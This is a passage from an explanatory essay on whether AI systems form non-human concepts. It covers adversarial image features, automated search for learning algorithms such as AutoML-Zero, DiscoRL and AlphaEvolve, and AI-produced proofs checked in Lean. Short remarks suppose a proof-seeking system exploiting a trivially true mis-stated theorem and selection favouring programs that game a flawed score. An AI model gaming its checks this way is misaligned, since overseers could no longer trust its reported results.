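Andrew Ilyas and colleagues found a stranger difference in 2019. Researchers already knew that a change too small for people to notice can make a network mistake a dog for a cat, and most considered this a malfunction. Ilyas and colleagues made such changes to a whole set of training pictures and relabelled each one with the network's mistaken answer. To a person, the new set showed dogs labelled as cats and ships labelled as frogs. They then trained a fresh network on this set and tested it on ordinary pictures with correct labels. It scored as high as 63%, where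 guessing among the ten categories would give 10%.

The network could have learned this only from the invisible changes, because the visible contents did not match the labels. The changes must have contained patterns that also help identify cats in ordinary pictures. So the network was relying on real regularities that people do not use, rather than simply malfunctioning.

Two later studies, both from 2023, qualified this. Ang Li and colleagues argued that such patterns are of little use to networks trained for other goals, such as filling in missing parts of a picture. That would make them shortcuts for one task rather than general facts about cats. Vijay Veerabadran and colleagues asked people which of two slightly altered pictures looked more like a cat. People picked the one altered to make a network classify it as a cat more often than chance, so they may be slightly sensitive to patterns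 they cannot describe.

Newer models have the same problem. In 2025 Zhaoyi Li and colleagues reported that faint changes to pictures misled GPT-4o, GPT-4.5 and o1 more than 90% of the time. The same models agree with people about most ordinary pictures, so that agreement does not show that a model recognises things the way people do.

### The world or the data

Networks might converge because they all learn about the same world, or because people supplied all their data. The vision networks that Huh and colleagues compared learned from pictures people chose to take, and the language models learned from text people chose to write. The networks could therefore agree because they all picked up photographers' habits, such as usually positioning a cup's handle the same way.

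*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) therefore recommends a modest reading of the hypothesis, in which networks converge on a statistical model of whatever produced their observations, including the photographers. A network can also predict its observations well without representing their cause, as happened with the models of planetary orbits in the section on old texts.

Comparing networks with brains does not show whether networks are approaching a true picture of reality or copying human habits. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) reasons that if networks approach an ideal picture of reality that brains share, whatever makes networks more alike should also make them more like brains. But people wrote the text the networks learned from, so copying human habits would produce the same result.

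A better experiment would vary the human contribution to the data and keep the world the same. Researchers could train one network on people's photographs of a city and another on the same number of pictures taken there by cameras pointing in random directions at random times. They would then compare the agreement between these two networks with the agreement between two networks trained on separate collections of people's photographs. The two figures should be close if the world drives convergence, but the first should be lower if people's choices drive it.

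Random cameras mostly record sky, walls and pavement, so the second network might differ only because it had seen fewer kinds of object. Researchers would have to match the variety of the two collections without letting people select the pictures. They would also need to repeat the comparison with different network designs and training goals, since networks built alike may agree for that reason alone. Even then, human vision would still influence the data, because ordinary cameras record three colours to match human eyes. Using radar or sonar instead would remove that influence.

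There is already some evidence that human examples are not necessary. The addition network found the circle without them, and AlphaZero found many human chess concepts without human games. But nobody has defined the task of seeing a city as exactly as people defined those two tasks.

### What would make a concept non-human

To call a concept non-human, we need more than a pattern that nobody has named, because a large network contains countless patterns that do nothing. A reasonable definition is that a pattern in a network is a non-human concept, for certain people at a certain time, if:

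1. changing it changes what the network does in a consistent way over many inputs;
2. it helps the network to predict or achieve something in new cases;
3. no fairly short description in those people's own concepts picks out the same cases.

The circular method of addition does not qualify as a non-human concept, because a few lines of trigonometry describe it. The chess concepts from AlphaZero may have qualified until grandmasters learned them. The invisible patterns in cat pictures are good candidates, at least in networks that rely on them.

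Researchers can show that they have failed to find a short description, but not that none exists. Modular multiplication would have seemed to lack one until researchers tried a different kind of mathematics. What a pattern stands for can also be unclear. If a network's "elephant" pattern responds both to elephants and to cats with elephant skin, it might mean "elephant", with some errors, or "wrinkled grey surface", with none. On the second reading, the concept is perfectly human. Philosophers call this the disjunction problem, and *The Concept of Representation in ML* treats it as a practical difficulty for claims about convergence.

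The philosopher Donald Davidson raised a deeper objection in his 1974 paper "On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme". He argued that it makes no sense to suppose there could be a whole system of concepts that nobody could translate into ours. Such a system would have to be largely true, or it would not be a way of understanding the world. But we understand what it is for a sentence in another language to be true by translating it. For example, the German sentence "Schnee ist weiss" is true if and only if snow is white. Nobody could say what would make a sentence true in this way if nobody could translate it, so we would have no grounds for calling it true, or even for calling it a sentence rather than a noise.

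Davidson thought partial differences in concepts make sense only against a background of agreement. To work out what someone means by an unfamiliar word, we must assume they are right about most other things. Otherwise we could not tell an unusual concept from an ordinary mistake.

This argument does not refute the definition above, because the definition relies on such a background. People know what it means to win at chess, so they can tell that AlphaZero's unfamiliar plans are good. Ilyas and colleagues could show that invisible patterns carry information about cats because they already had the concept of a cat. If a network's states matched no human description and its outputs served no recognisable purpose, nobody could check whether those states helped it achieve anything, so by this definition nobody could identify concepts in it.

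Thomas Nagel objected in 1986 that an argument like Davidson's confuses what exists with what we can understand. He imagined people who never develop beyond a mental age of nine and so could not understand Maxwell's equations of electromagnetism. They would be wrong to conclude that no one could have concepts beyond theirs. Nagel seems right that concepts beyond ours might exist, though Davidson's point still holds for the concepts anyone could have evidence of.

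The dispute matters less for neural networks than it seems, because people usually understand the input and the result. They know what a Go position is and what counts as a win, even if they can't follow the calculation that connects them. Davidson's argument requires some common ground of this kind, but it doesn't limit how much of the calculation people might be unable to translate.

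## Learning algorithms discovered by machines

The addition network found its own way to add, but people wrote the procedure that adjusted its weights. The same is true of AlphaZero and R1-Zero. Some researchers have tried to automate this step too, by having a machine search for the learning method.

### Evolving an algorithm from empty programs

Earlier automated searches usually chose among network layers that experts had designed. In *AutoML-Zero* (2020), Real, Liang and colleagues at Google argued that such components bias the search towards algorithms people already use. They searched instead for complete learning algorithms made of basic mathematical operations.

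Each candidate was a short program in three parts. One part set up the memory, another predicted the answer for an example, and the third changed the memory after receiving the correct answer. The programs could use 65 operations, such as multiplying a list of numbers by a constant. Real and colleagues chose operations that students typically learn by the end of high school, and left out derivatives and anything specific to machine learning.

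The search began with a population of empty programs. In each cycle it picked about ten at random, copied the one that had learned its tasks best, made a random change to the copy and discarded the oldest program. Good algorithms are extremely rare among random programs. Even for fitting a simple linear formula to data, only about one in ten million did better than the standard method. Evolutionary search does better than random guessing because it can keep a small improvement and build on it.

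In one experiment, the researchers labelled the data with a small network whose weights they had set at random. When they ran the search on only one such task, it produced a program with that network's weights written into it. When they ran it on 100 tasks with different weights, writing in the weights no longer worked, and the search found backpropagation, the standard procedure for calculating how much each weight contributed to an error.

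This result is less surprising than it sounds, because in that experiment the researchers allowed only the operations that such a network needs and fixed the program's length to match the known solution. One of the operations was a step function, which gives 0 for negative numbers and 1 for positive ones. This is the slope of the function that replaces negative values with zero, so the search had to find where to use the slope but did not have to derive it.

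The main experiment dropped these restrictions. The programs had to tell two categories apart, such as two kinds of object in small photographs. In 13 of 20 runs, the resulting algorithm beat a simple hand-designed network on pairs of categories that the search had not used. The best one scored 84.1% on a final test with new pictures, compared with 82.2% for the hand-designed network. It added noise to its inputs, rescaled every weight change to the same size, and predicted with the sum of the weights from every stage of training. Researchers already used closely related techniques for all three steps.

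Different tasks also led to different algorithms. The researchers started a further set of runs from a working network instead of empty programs. When they cut training short, all 30 runs produced a learning step that shrank over time, compared with 3 of 30 when training was longer. When the task had ten categories instead of two, 24 of 30 runs set the size of the learning step from the average of the network's weights. Real and colleagues say they do not know why.

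As with AlphaZero's chess concepts, a search may find a familiar technique because the technique is useful, not because anybody taught it. But the language the programs were written in also affected what the search could find. It handled one example at a time, so no program could use batch normalisation, a common technique that compares many examples at once. It also had no loops, so the search could produce a deep network only by discovering each layer separately. Real and colleagues acknowledge this remaining human bias. Lenat had similarly traced some of AM's success to the programming language Lisp.

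### What a reinforcement learner predicts

Co-Reyes et al. (2021), in *Evolving Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, applied a similar search to learning by reward. Starting from scratch on simple tasks, it rediscovered temporal-difference learning, which Sutton had set out in the 1980s. In this method, an agent (the system that is learning to act) estimates the total reward it can still expect from its present situation, known as the value. After each action, it corrects the estimate:

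new estimate = old estimate + step × (reward + next estimate − old estimate).

Most hand-designed reinforcement learning methods use some kind of value, an estimate of the reward an agent will receive in the future. Suppose an agent expects 5 more points, then receives 1 and now expects 6 more. Its old estimate was 2 too low, so with a step size of 0.1 it raises that estimate to 5.2. The 2020 paper *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* investigated whether a machine could find an alternative to values, and described a method that learns both what an agent should predict and how it should learn from the prediction.

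### DiscoRL's two loops

A Google DeepMind team that included David Silver developed this idea on a much larger scale and published the result, DiscoRL, in *Nature* (Oh, Kemaev and colleagues, 2025). DiscoRL's learning rule is a neural network, called the meta-network, so it does not have to take the form of an equation that a person might write.

The inner loop trains agents. Each agent is a network that plays its own game and outputs a probability for every action, along with a list of extra numbers that have no assigned meaning. The meta-network takes these outputs and the rewards as input and sets targets for the probabilities and the extra numbers. The agent then adjusts its weights to bring its outputs closer to the targets.

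The outer loop trains the rule. It measures how well the agents play after learning for a while, calculates which small change to the meta-network would have made them play better, and makes that change. The meta-network starts with random weights, so the first agents learn nothing useful from it.

A rule with only one adjustable number, *θ*, shows how this works. Suppose an agent chooses the right move with probability *p*, starting at 50%, and the rule after each success is

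new *p* = *p* + θ(1 − *p*).

| | Start | After one success | After two successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| θ = 0.1 | 50% | 55% | 59.5% |
| θ = 0.2 | 50% | 60% | 68% |

The larger *θ* leads to better play, so the outer loop raises it. In a game with a lot of luck, a large *θ* would make the agent overreact to accidental successes, so the outer loop would lower it to improve play. DiscoRL adjusts all the weights of the meta-network in this way at once.

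Once the outer loop has finished, the rule stays fixed and can train new agents from scratch. It contains no strategy for any particular game, so it can be useful in games that were not used to discover it.

### Results and new predictions

The first version, Disco57, was discovered using 57 Atari video games. It outperformed earlier hand-designed rules on those games, scoring 13.86 according to *[Paper Notes] Discovering state-of-the-art reinforcement learning algorithms* (2026), a reader's summary. The score is the average of the middle half of the results, on a scale where random play is 0 and a human player is 1.

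The comparison gives Disco57 an advantage because the outer loop had adjusted it to do well on these same games, although people have also spent years tuning their own rules on Atari. Its performance on other tasks is better evidence. Oh and colleagues tested the rule without further adjustment on ProcGen, a set of games with randomly generated levels, and DMLab-30, a set of three-dimensional tasks. They then added both sets to the training games to produce Disco103, and tested the two rules on Crafter, NetHack and Sokoban, which neither had been trained on. They report that DiscoRL beat the best existing methods or was competitive with them on several benchmarks, and that it improved with more varied training games.

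The researchers also found that some of the agents' extra numbers predicted an unusually large reward, and others predicted how undecided the agent would be about its moves a little later. A value doesn't provide either prediction, because it combines all expected rewards into one total. A value of 10 could mean one prize of 10 points soon or ten prizes of 1 point spread over a minute. Nobody had told the agents to predict these things, but a person can describe them in a phrase, so they would not count as non-human concepts by the definition in the previous section. The network may also use predictions that nobody has managed to describe.

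People had still decided that a learning rule should set targets for an agent's outputs, that the agent should adjust its weights in small steps towards those targets, and that reward should measure success. The search could not have found a rule that departed from any of these decisions. The outer loop also improves one rule through small changes, so it is unlikely to produce a rule based on a completely different idea.

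### Replacing the human games

People had also designed all the training games. *GREMLIN* (Gaspard, 2026), an experiment by an independent researcher, used the same discovery method with 16 games made from random neural networks. In each game, a random network determined how the 32 numbers describing the situation changed after an action. Half the reward depended on whether the agent's action matched the choice of a second random network, and half on a score from a third, so nobody had chosen what counted as good play.

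The resulting rule helped new agents learn. It did better than the untrained rule on all 26 games tested, including six that people had designed. On one of these, a simulated moon landing, the average scores were:

| Learning rule | Moon landing score |
|---|---|
| Untrained rule | −185 |
| Rule learned from random games | 47 |
| Disco103 | 94 |
| DQN, a hand-designed method | 188 |

DQN beat Gaspard's rule on all six human-designed games, and Disco103 beat it on five. The random games may have taught the rule too little about planning ahead, but it also had far less training than Disco103. DiscoRL used 2,048 of Google's AI chip cores for 60 hours to discover Disco103, while Gaspard used eight ordinary graphics processors for about 77 hours each. Separating the two explanations would require training a rule on human-designed games with as little computation as Gaspard used.

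DQN also beat Disco103 on four of the six games. These agents were small, trained briefly and received simple lists of numbers instead of pictures, so this does not contradict DeepMind's results. But it suggests Disco103's advantage over hand-designed rules depends on such conditions.

Gaspard's work also kept some human influence. He designed the family of random games and kept only those on which a version of DQN learned to beat simple patterns of play. This excluded any game on which that hand-designed algorithm failed, even if some unknown algorithm would have learned it easily.

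### AlphaEvolve

AutoML-Zero made random changes to its programs, most of which were useless. *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ et al., 2025) describes a Google DeepMind system in which a language model proposes the changes instead. The system gives the model some of the better programs found so far, with their scores, and prompts it to improve them. A separate program, the evaluator, runs and scores each new version, and the system stores the promising ones for later rounds.

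This approach deliberately brings human knowledge back into the search. The Gemini models that propose changes have learned from a great deal of human code, and they guess much better than chance. Novikov and colleagues say that thousands of proposals are enough, whereas AutoML-Zero tested thousands of programs a second on every processor core. The evaluator can reject the models' mistakes, so the results can be better than anything the models would have written in one attempt.

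AlphaEvolve's best-known result concerns multiplying matrices, which are square or rectangular tables of numbers. The school method needs eight multiplications for two 2-by-2 tables. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to do it with seven. One entry of the answer is a₁₁b₁₂ + a₁₂b₂₂, for example, and Strassen calculates it as

a₁₁(b₁₂ − b₂₂) + (a₁₁ + a₁₂)b₂₂.

This also takes two multiplications, but both products are reused in other entries, which saves one multiplication overall. A 4-by-4 table can be treated as a 2-by-2 table whose entries are 2-by-2 tables. Using Strassen's method at both levels takes 7 × 7 = 49 multiplications instead of 64. AlphaEvolve found a method that takes 48.

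AlphaEvolve did so indirectly, by improving an ordinary program that Novikov and colleagues supplied. The program searches for multiplication methods by gradually adjusting numbers. AlphaEvolve's 15 rounds of changes included adding random noise and penalising numbers that were far from a whole or half number. The researchers had suggested the penalty by asking for nearly whole numbers in their instructions. They had also translated the problem into a form that mathematicians had developed since Strassen.

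### The dispute over 48 multiplications

Google DeepMind (2025) announced the result as an improvement on the best method known "in this setting", and critics questioned how much that phrase excluded. *About That 4x4 Matrix Multiplication Result* points out that Abraham Waksman published a method in 1970 that uses only 46 multiplications.

Waksman's method relies on *ab* being equal to *ba*. This is true of numbers but generally false of matrices, so the method fails when the entries are themselves matrices. Strassen's and AlphaEvolve's methods still work in that case, so they can be applied repeatedly to multiply larger matrices. Multiplying two 1,024-by-1,024 matrices takes five levels of the 4-by-4 method, which requires 49⁵, or about 282 million, multiplications with Strassen's method and 48⁵, or about 255 million, with AlphaEvolve's. Novikov and colleagues mention the older methods in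 a footnote and exclude them for this reason. Their claim is correct as they define it, but a method that uses fewer multiplications for two 4-by-4 matrices of ordinary numbers had already existed for 55 years.

AlphaEvolve's method also needed complex numbers, which involve the square root of −1. In *A non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4×4 matrices using 48 non-complex multiplications*, Dumas, Pernet and Sedoglavic (2025) used the problem's known symmetries to convert the method into one that uses ordinary fractions. They mention that another group had announced a similar result before AlphaEvolve. Epoch AI's *The Rank of the 4×4 Matrix-Multiplication Tensor* nevertheless credits AlphaEvolve with the first 48-multiplication method over the complex numbers, and lists 48 as still the best.

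AlphaEvolve has also helped to train its own successors. Google reports that it found a better way to divide up one of the calculations used in training Gemini, which made that calculation 23% faster on average and cut total training time by 1%. The change saves time but doesn't alter what the model learns or the learning method that people designed.

Users must do a lot of work before the search can start. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) notes that the user typically provides the evaluator. According to *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), specialists spent many months working out which goals and constraints would lead AlphaEvolve to valid solutions.

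| System | Building blocks | Search space | Test tasks | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoML-Zero | 65 mathematical operations | Three-part programs that handle one example at a time | Pairs of categories from two picture collections | Accuracy on examples withheld from training |
| DiscoRL | Neural networks adjusted in small steps | Rules that set targets for an agent's outputs | 57 or 103 games that people designed | Reward the agents earn |
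| AlphaEvolve | Language models trained on human text and code | Changes to the parts of a program that the user marks | Problems the user chooses | Evaluator the user writes |

### Whether human influence fades

If machines increasingly design their successors, the human contribution might seem bound to disappear. If each generation replaced a random tenth of the design, about 12% (0.9²⁰) of the original human parts would remain after 20 generations. AutoML-Zero went further in one sense, since it started with empty programs and people wrote none of the instructions in the result.

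But the score's influence does not fade in this way, because the score is applied again in every generation. Choosing the best of ten programs can convey up to 3.3 bits of information about what the score favours, so a thousand such choices can convey up to 3,300 bits, enough to specify a good part of a short program. A flaw in the score is therefore more serious than a flaw in one of the original parts, which later generations can replace. Selection will keep favouring programs that better exploit the flawed score. If AlphaEvolve's evaluator had accepted answers that were nearly right, the search would probably have filled up with methods that multiply matrices slightly wrongly. Novikov and colleagues prevented this by rounding the numbers before checking them.

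This reply is right about human aims but proves less about human reasoning. AutoML-Zero scored programs by how accurately they sorted pictures, and which programs did well depended on the pictures and on mathematics. People chose the pictures, but nobody knew that the average of the weights would make a good learning step. The score therefore conveyed mostly information that its designers did not have. Gaspard's random games are a more extreme case, because the only human aim left in them was to earn more reward, whatever the reward was for.

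The limits of the search space can also persist. Selection cannot favour a program that the language cannot express, so AutoML-Zero would not have found batch normalisation however many generations it ran. A machine could extend its own language, or even propose a new score, but it would need a standard for judging whether the change was an improvement. People would have to supply the first such standard, though it might include very little about how to meet it.

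### AI doing AI research

AI companies now say that their models do part of this work. In September 2026, OpenAI announced that it had built an "automated research intern" that could complete well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the company's research priorities. Anthropic said the same month that Claude had led 26% of its AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1% in February. Both companies measured their own results, and Anthropic used its own models to rate the work.

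Kirgis and colleagues tested research agents independently in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026). They gave the agents six days, thousands of dollars' worth of computing and the central questions of two unpublished papers, then asked the papers' authors to grade the results. The agents did all the engineering without help but made no substantial progress on the questions.

Two papers are too few to establish how often this would happen. The graders already had their own answers and might have undervalued a good answer of a different kind. But the results are compatible with the companies' claims, because a system can do a large share of the work on a question without being able to answer it. They also suggest that in mid-2026 agents were much better at carrying out research than at deciding what would count as progress. AutoML-Zero, DiscoRL and AlphaEvolve all left that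 decision to people.

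## AI-made mathematics and the limits of formal proof

Mathematicians still decide which questions are worth asking, but about a century ago they wrote down exact rules for what counts as a proof, and a computer can apply them. A program can compare a machine's reasoning with a human standard more directly in mathematics than in any other field.

### How a proof checker works

Lean is a programming language for writing mathematical statements and proofs, together with a program that checks the proofs. A complete theorem can take two lines:

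```
theorem swap (p q : Prop) (h : p ∧ q) : q ∧ p :=
  ⟨h.2, h.1⟩
```

The first line names the theorem "swap" and states that, for any two statements *p* and *q*, a proof *h* of "*p* and *q*" gives a proof of "*q* and *p*". The second line supplies that proof. The first half of *h*, written h.1, is a proof of *p*, and the second half, h.2, is a proof of *q*. The angle brackets join them in the new order. If someone typed h.1 before h.2, Lean would reject the line because it would have a proof of *p* where a proof of *q* belongs.

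Lean treats each statement as a type of object and each proof as an object of that type. The idea comes from type theory, which Bertrand Russell introduced in 1903 after finding a paradox about the set of all sets that are not members of themselves. Most mathematicians learn set theory instead, which avoids the paradox in another way. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) cites work from 1997 that translates each theory into the other, with some extra axioms added to set theory. The choice between them therefore makes little difference to which ordinary theorems a machine can prove.

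Human concepts enter more through Mathlib, a shared library that most large Lean proofs build on. Hales counts nearly 300,000 theorems and over 100,000 definitions in it, from more than 700 contributors.

A checker cannot tell whether a statement means what its author intended. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, gives an example on his blog in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026):

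∀ a b c n : ℕ, n ≥ 3 → a^n + b^n ≠ c^n

This statement looks like Fermat's Last Theorem, but it is false because Lean's natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean would accept it as a well-formed statement but reject any proof of it. The opposite mistake, adding a condition that no numbers satisfy, is more dangerous because it would make the theorem trivially true, and a system rewarded for finding proofs would probably find the trivial proof.

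### How AlphaProof learns from Lean

Google DeepMind's AlphaProof uses Lean's acceptance or rejection of a proof as its reward signal. Its network receives the current state of a proof (what is known and what remains to be proved) and suggests next steps. Lean carries out a step and returns what still needs to be proved. In the example above, one step could split the goal "*q* and *p*" into two smaller goals, *q* and *p*, and *h* then proves both.

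AlphaProof explores possible proof steps with a tree search like AlphaZero's, adapted for proofs that split into several goals. A Go player has to find only one good move, but every goal in a split must be proved, so AlphaProof judges a split by its hardest goal. When Lean confirms a complete proof, the network trains on the proof's steps.

People had written far too few problems in Lean to train AlphaProof, so DeepMind had a language model translate problems from ordinary language into millions of Lean statements. Many translations were wrong, but this did little harm because a mistranslated problem is still a definite statement that AlphaProof can try to prove or disprove. When a problem was very hard, the system also generated variations of it and trained on those before trying the original again.

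At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, AlphaProof solved three of the six problems, including one that only five contestants solved. Together with a separate geometry program, it scored enough for a silver medal, although people translated the problems by hand and AlphaProof took up to three days on them. The AlphaProof paper appeared in *Nature* in November 2025, according to a timeline by Lean FRO, the non-profit that develops Lean. AlphaProof's network first learned from human mathematics, code and Lean proofs, unlike AlphaZero, which started from scratch.

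Lean's rules determine what counts as a proof but hardly limit how anyone finds one. If there are 50 plausible steps at every point, there are about 10³⁴ ways to write twenty steps, and the rules offer little help in choosing which to try. A mathematician may find a valid proof through a picture or a lucky guess, and a machine may find it through a process nobody can describe, but Lean checks the proof in the same way. If a machine searches only where people would, its training data is a more likely cause than the checker's logic.

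### The refutation of an Erdős conjecture

In 1946 the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among *n* points on a plane can be exactly one unit apart. A row of points spaced one unit apart gives *n* − 1 pairs. A square grid gives about 2*n*. For example, 25 points in a five-by-five grid form 40 pairs.

Erdős did better by choosing a longer distance in the grid and then shrinking the grid. For example, a point in the middle of a large grid has 12 points at distance 5, compared with 4 at distance 1. Four of the 12 lie along its row and column, and the other 8 are 3 steps away in one direction and 4 in the other, because 3² + 4² = 5². Each pair has two ends, so a large grid of *n* points contains about 6*n* pairs at distance 5. Shrinking the grid to a fifth of its size puts the points in each of these pairs one unit apart.

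To see where the 12 points come from, mathematicians use the Gaussian integers, numbers of the form *a* + *bi*, where *i* is the square root of −1. The point 3 across and 4 up becomes 3 + 4*i*. In this system 5 is not prime, since it equals (2 + *i*)(2 − *i*), and there are three ways to multiply two of its factors:

- (2 + *i*)² = 3 + 4*i*
- (2 − *i*)² = 3 − 4*i*
- (2 + *i*)(2 − *i*) = 5

Multiplying each result by 1, −1, *i* or −*i* rotates it by quarter turns, which gives 3 × 4 = 12 points. Distances that involve more primes of this kind give more points. With the best choice for each *n*, the number of pairs grows like

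n^(1 + C / log log n),

where *C* is a constant. As *n* increases, the exponent sinks very slowly towards 1. Erdős conjectured that every arrangement has this fate, and for nearly 80 years most specialists agreed.

OpenAI (2026) announced in May that one of its general-purpose reasoning models had disproved the conjecture. For infinitely many values of *n*, the proof gives an arrangement of *n* points with at least n^(1 + δ) pairs, for some fixed δ > 0. Will Sawin of Princeton then showed that δ can be 0.014. Even for 10^100 points, n^0.014 is only about 25, but n^(1 + δ) with any fixed δ > 0 eventually outgrows Erdős's construction, and the conjecture had ruled out such growth.

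The model kept Erdős's basic idea but replaced the Gaussian integers with more complicated number systems that have richer symmetries. To prove that suitable systems exist, it used infinite class field towers, which are endless sequences of number systems that each extend the one before. It also used a 1960s theory by Evgeny Golod and Igor Shafarevich that shows when such sequences occur. Algebraic number theorists knew these tools well, but OpenAI reports that their use in plane geometry was a great surprise.

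Outside mathematicians checked the proof and wrote a companion paper. By late June, Boris Alexeev of OpenAI had used a newer model to produce a complete Lean version.

The mathematicians who commented in OpenAI's announcement disagreed somewhat about how new the ideas were. The number theorist Arul Shankar said that current models "are capable of having original ingenious ideas". Noga Alon, a leading specialist in the field, called the result outstanding and its use of known tools elegant. Thomas Bloom asked whether the proof taught anything new about the problem and answered with "a moderated yes". He described AI as helping people explore a cathedral they had built themselves. OpenAI chose whom to consult and which comments to publish, but the enthusiasm went beyond politeness. Ars Technica's *An OpenAI model solved a famous math problem that stumped humans* (2026) reports that Daniel Litt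 called the result the first produced autonomously by AI that excited him for its own sake.

The computer scientist Sendhil Mullainathan takes a position in between. According to *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破* (Zhang, 2026), a Chinese newspaper article on whether AI can make breakthroughs like Einstein's, he regards the proof as real conceptual progress. The model introduced some small new abstractions rather than simply searching by brute force, but it was still combining ideas already in the mathematical literature.

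These judgements are compatible because the parts were old but their combination was new, and the model added something of its own to make them fit. This goes beyond the voting that helped ChessFormer, because a vote among experts would have upheld the conjecture. It also differs from an October 2025 episode described in The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened*. An OpenAI manager announced solutions to ten Erdős problems listed as unsolved, but GPT-5 had only found existing papers that the keeper of the list had missed.

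### Navier–Stokes and the 722 manuscripts

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. One of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, each with a $1 million prize from the Clay Mathematics Institute, is to determine whether a smooth three-dimensional flow always stays smooth or can "blow up", reaching infinite speed in a finite time. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI published *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, a proof that such a flow can blow up, along with a Lean version. About 10,000 AI agents had worked on the proof for 88 hours.

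In this proof an outside force acts on a fluid that starts at rest. Clay's official problem statement permits such a force, and the institute said the problem had "apparently been settled", as Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations* reports. The mathematicians Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, who had been working on related equations, questioned whether OpenAI had drawn on their drafts, which OpenAI denied. The dispute affects how much of the proof one can credit to the machine, and the Lean check cannot help resolve it.

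A team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge found in October that the Lean code does not match the argument in the accompanying paper. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up*, Hansen thinks the code does solve the problem, and OpenAI says its models may have produced two different proofs. The Lean check therefore doesn't show that any particular step in the paper is correct.

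On 6 October OpenAI released 722 more manuscripts, in 372 groups of related results. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that OpenAI gave its model roughly 4,000 problems and published the results it considered significant. According to the repository, about 42% of the main results had a Lean formalisation, and Buzzard says about 45% of the papers have some Lean code.

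A paper can come with Lean code that does not check its main theorem. Buzzard reports that for about 38 of 290 theorems with code, the code did not even state the paper's main theorem. One manuscript claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a question in algebra open since 1960, but the Lean code proves only one of its corollaries. OpenAI had not claimed otherwise, and Buzzard thinks it probably published before some of the formalisations were complete.

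Errors appeared within a day. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because a wrong sign in one had spread to two others, and revised another fourteen. None of the three had a Lean version. Buzzard looked at thirty manuscripts in his own area, number theory, and found seven relevant. Only one of those seven had a formal check.

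Reviewers gave mixed verdicts on the rest. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that Andrew Sutherland of MIT expects most of the results to be correct or repairable, but some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. He wants OpenAI to publish the problems its model failed to solve. Without those, nobody can tell what kind of mathematics it is bad at. Several mathematicians also suspected that the model had posed some of the questions itself, because those questions were so specific or went against what experts believed. If they are right, people no longer choose all of the problems. OpenAI did not answer when *Scientific American* asked about this possibility.

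On 26 October OpenAI said it had proved that Yang–Mills theory, which underlies particle physics, exists in the mathematical sense. Proving this is part of another Millennium problem. A group of physicists later released the Lean code. Peter Woit argues in *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt* that the code proves a weak form of existence, which the official problem explicitly excludes unless further results accompany it. Lean can confirm a proof of the weaker statement, but people have to decide whether that statement is the one the prize requires.

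### A proof that its author does not fully understand

On 20 November Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis that he had found with the company's model Claude. The hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859, implies that the prime numbers stray as little as possible from their expected frequency. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, almost seven times as long as Mathlib. Reading it at one line a second for eight hours a day would take about 590 days.

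A day later, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof after four checks:

1. The statement was correct. It was already in Mathlib, and experts had examined it carefully.
2. The code compiled without errors, as dozens of people confirmed on their own machines.
3. The code proved that statement and not a similar one. Two independent tools compared them.
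4. The proof was valid. Several checkers, written by different people in different programming languages, accepted it.

The fourth check matters because a proof checker can have bugs, and Lean has had one that could let a false proof through. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that a mistake in one program is unlikely to recur in all the others.

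Alpöge chose the approach and steered the work towards a simpler version of the problem that he understood. After that, he wrote, Claude "far outpaced me" and supplied key steps. He admitted that he was not yet an expert in those parts and that his summary of them might make no sense. Brian Conrad of Stanford called it outrageous to release a proof in this state, while Frank Calegari of Chicago defended Alpöge and wrote that the work on the hypothesis could now begin. Both reactions appear in the Hindustan Times article *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems*.

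The same day, Alpöge and Buckmaster claimed a Navier–Stokes blow-up with no outside force. They had not released the numerical data for one key step, so nobody else could fully check the result.

### Whether machine proofs use human concepts

Anyone can trace each step of a Lean proof back to axioms and rules that people wrote. This guarantees that the proof can in principle be translated into human terms, but a proof with 17 million such steps can still follow a plan that nobody understands. Under the definition given earlier, that plan is a non-human concept if it has no fairly short description in human terms.

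It does for the Erdős proof, since mathematicians could explain the construction in a companion paper. The answer is less clear for the Navier–Stokes proof. In NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026), James Maynard of Oxford said that it had been very difficult to extract any human understanding from the proof, and Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown said that its 166 pages were "not written for humans". But Gómez-Serrano thought it could advance the field after serious rewriting, which suggests that the difficulty comes more from bad exposition than from foreign ideas. Alpöge likewise says that his code is "full of garbage" and expects most of the argument to turn out to be unnecessary.

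So far, the machine proofs that people have understood use human concepts. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because people will naturally understand such proofs first. A better test would examine the definitions that a machine adds to its library. If the machine repeatedly used one of them in unrelated proofs, and removing it made those proofs much longer, the definition would function as a concept. Mathematicians could then try to describe it, and they might succeed even after years of failure, as grandmasters did with AlphaZero's plans.

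### What Gödel's theorem states

A separate argument holds that formal logic limits machines whatever concepts they use. It rests on the first incompleteness theorem, which Kurt Gödel published in 1931. In the slightly stronger form that J. Barkley Rosser gave it in 1936, the theorem is:

*Let F be a consistent formal system whose axioms a program can list, and in which one can prove the basic facts about adding and multiplying whole numbers. Then there is a statement in the language of F that F neither proves nor disproves.*

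"Consistent" means that F never proves both a statement and its negation. The seven axioms known as Robinson arithmetic are enough for the "basic facts".

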